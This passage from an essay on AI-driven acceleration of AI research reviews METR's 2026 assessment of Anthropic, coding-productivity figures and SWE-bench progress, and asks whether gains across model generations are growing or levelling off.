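His picture of people "painfully" programming their way to superhuman AI is also out of date, at least when it comes to typing the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. His remark that learning algorithms level off at a task is more accurate for loops that use a fixed model than for successive models. In two years, models went from solving a few percent of the problems on SWE-bench to nearly all that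 the test can measure.

Walsh's main distinction, between doing a task well and improving the ability to do it, is still sound, as GPT-3.5's failure in the Self-Taught Optimizer shows. But it is no longer a reason to expect AI to lack the second ability, because GPT-4 had some of it in 2023.

### Whether the gains are growing

None of these studies shows that gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. To show this, a study would have to follow at least three generations and measure how much the first contributed to the second and the second to the third. The trend in TasteVal covers many generations, but it shows only that newer models choose experiments better. Most of that improvement could have come from human researchers and additional chips.

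In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more of it. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

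This is important evidence that the loop has begun to affect the pace of progress, but one doubling of research speed doesn't show whether later gains will grow or shrink. Over successive generations, speed could go from 1 to 2 and then to 4 and 8, or from 1 to 2 and then to only 2.5 and 2.75.

A doubling can also have causes other than AI. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. People achieved this by finding a new way to train models, before AI did much of the research. METR attributes the latest acceleration mainly to AI, but it is difficult to separate AI's contribution from other causes when the same company is also buying more chips and trying new methods.

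Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) considered whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and separately whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. If researchers had numerical answers to both questions for several successive models, they could see whether each generation speeds up the next by more than the previous one did.

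Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so the tests will need to improve too. A company could avoid part of this problem by having teams do the same research with the current model, the previous model and no model, and comparing how far they get.
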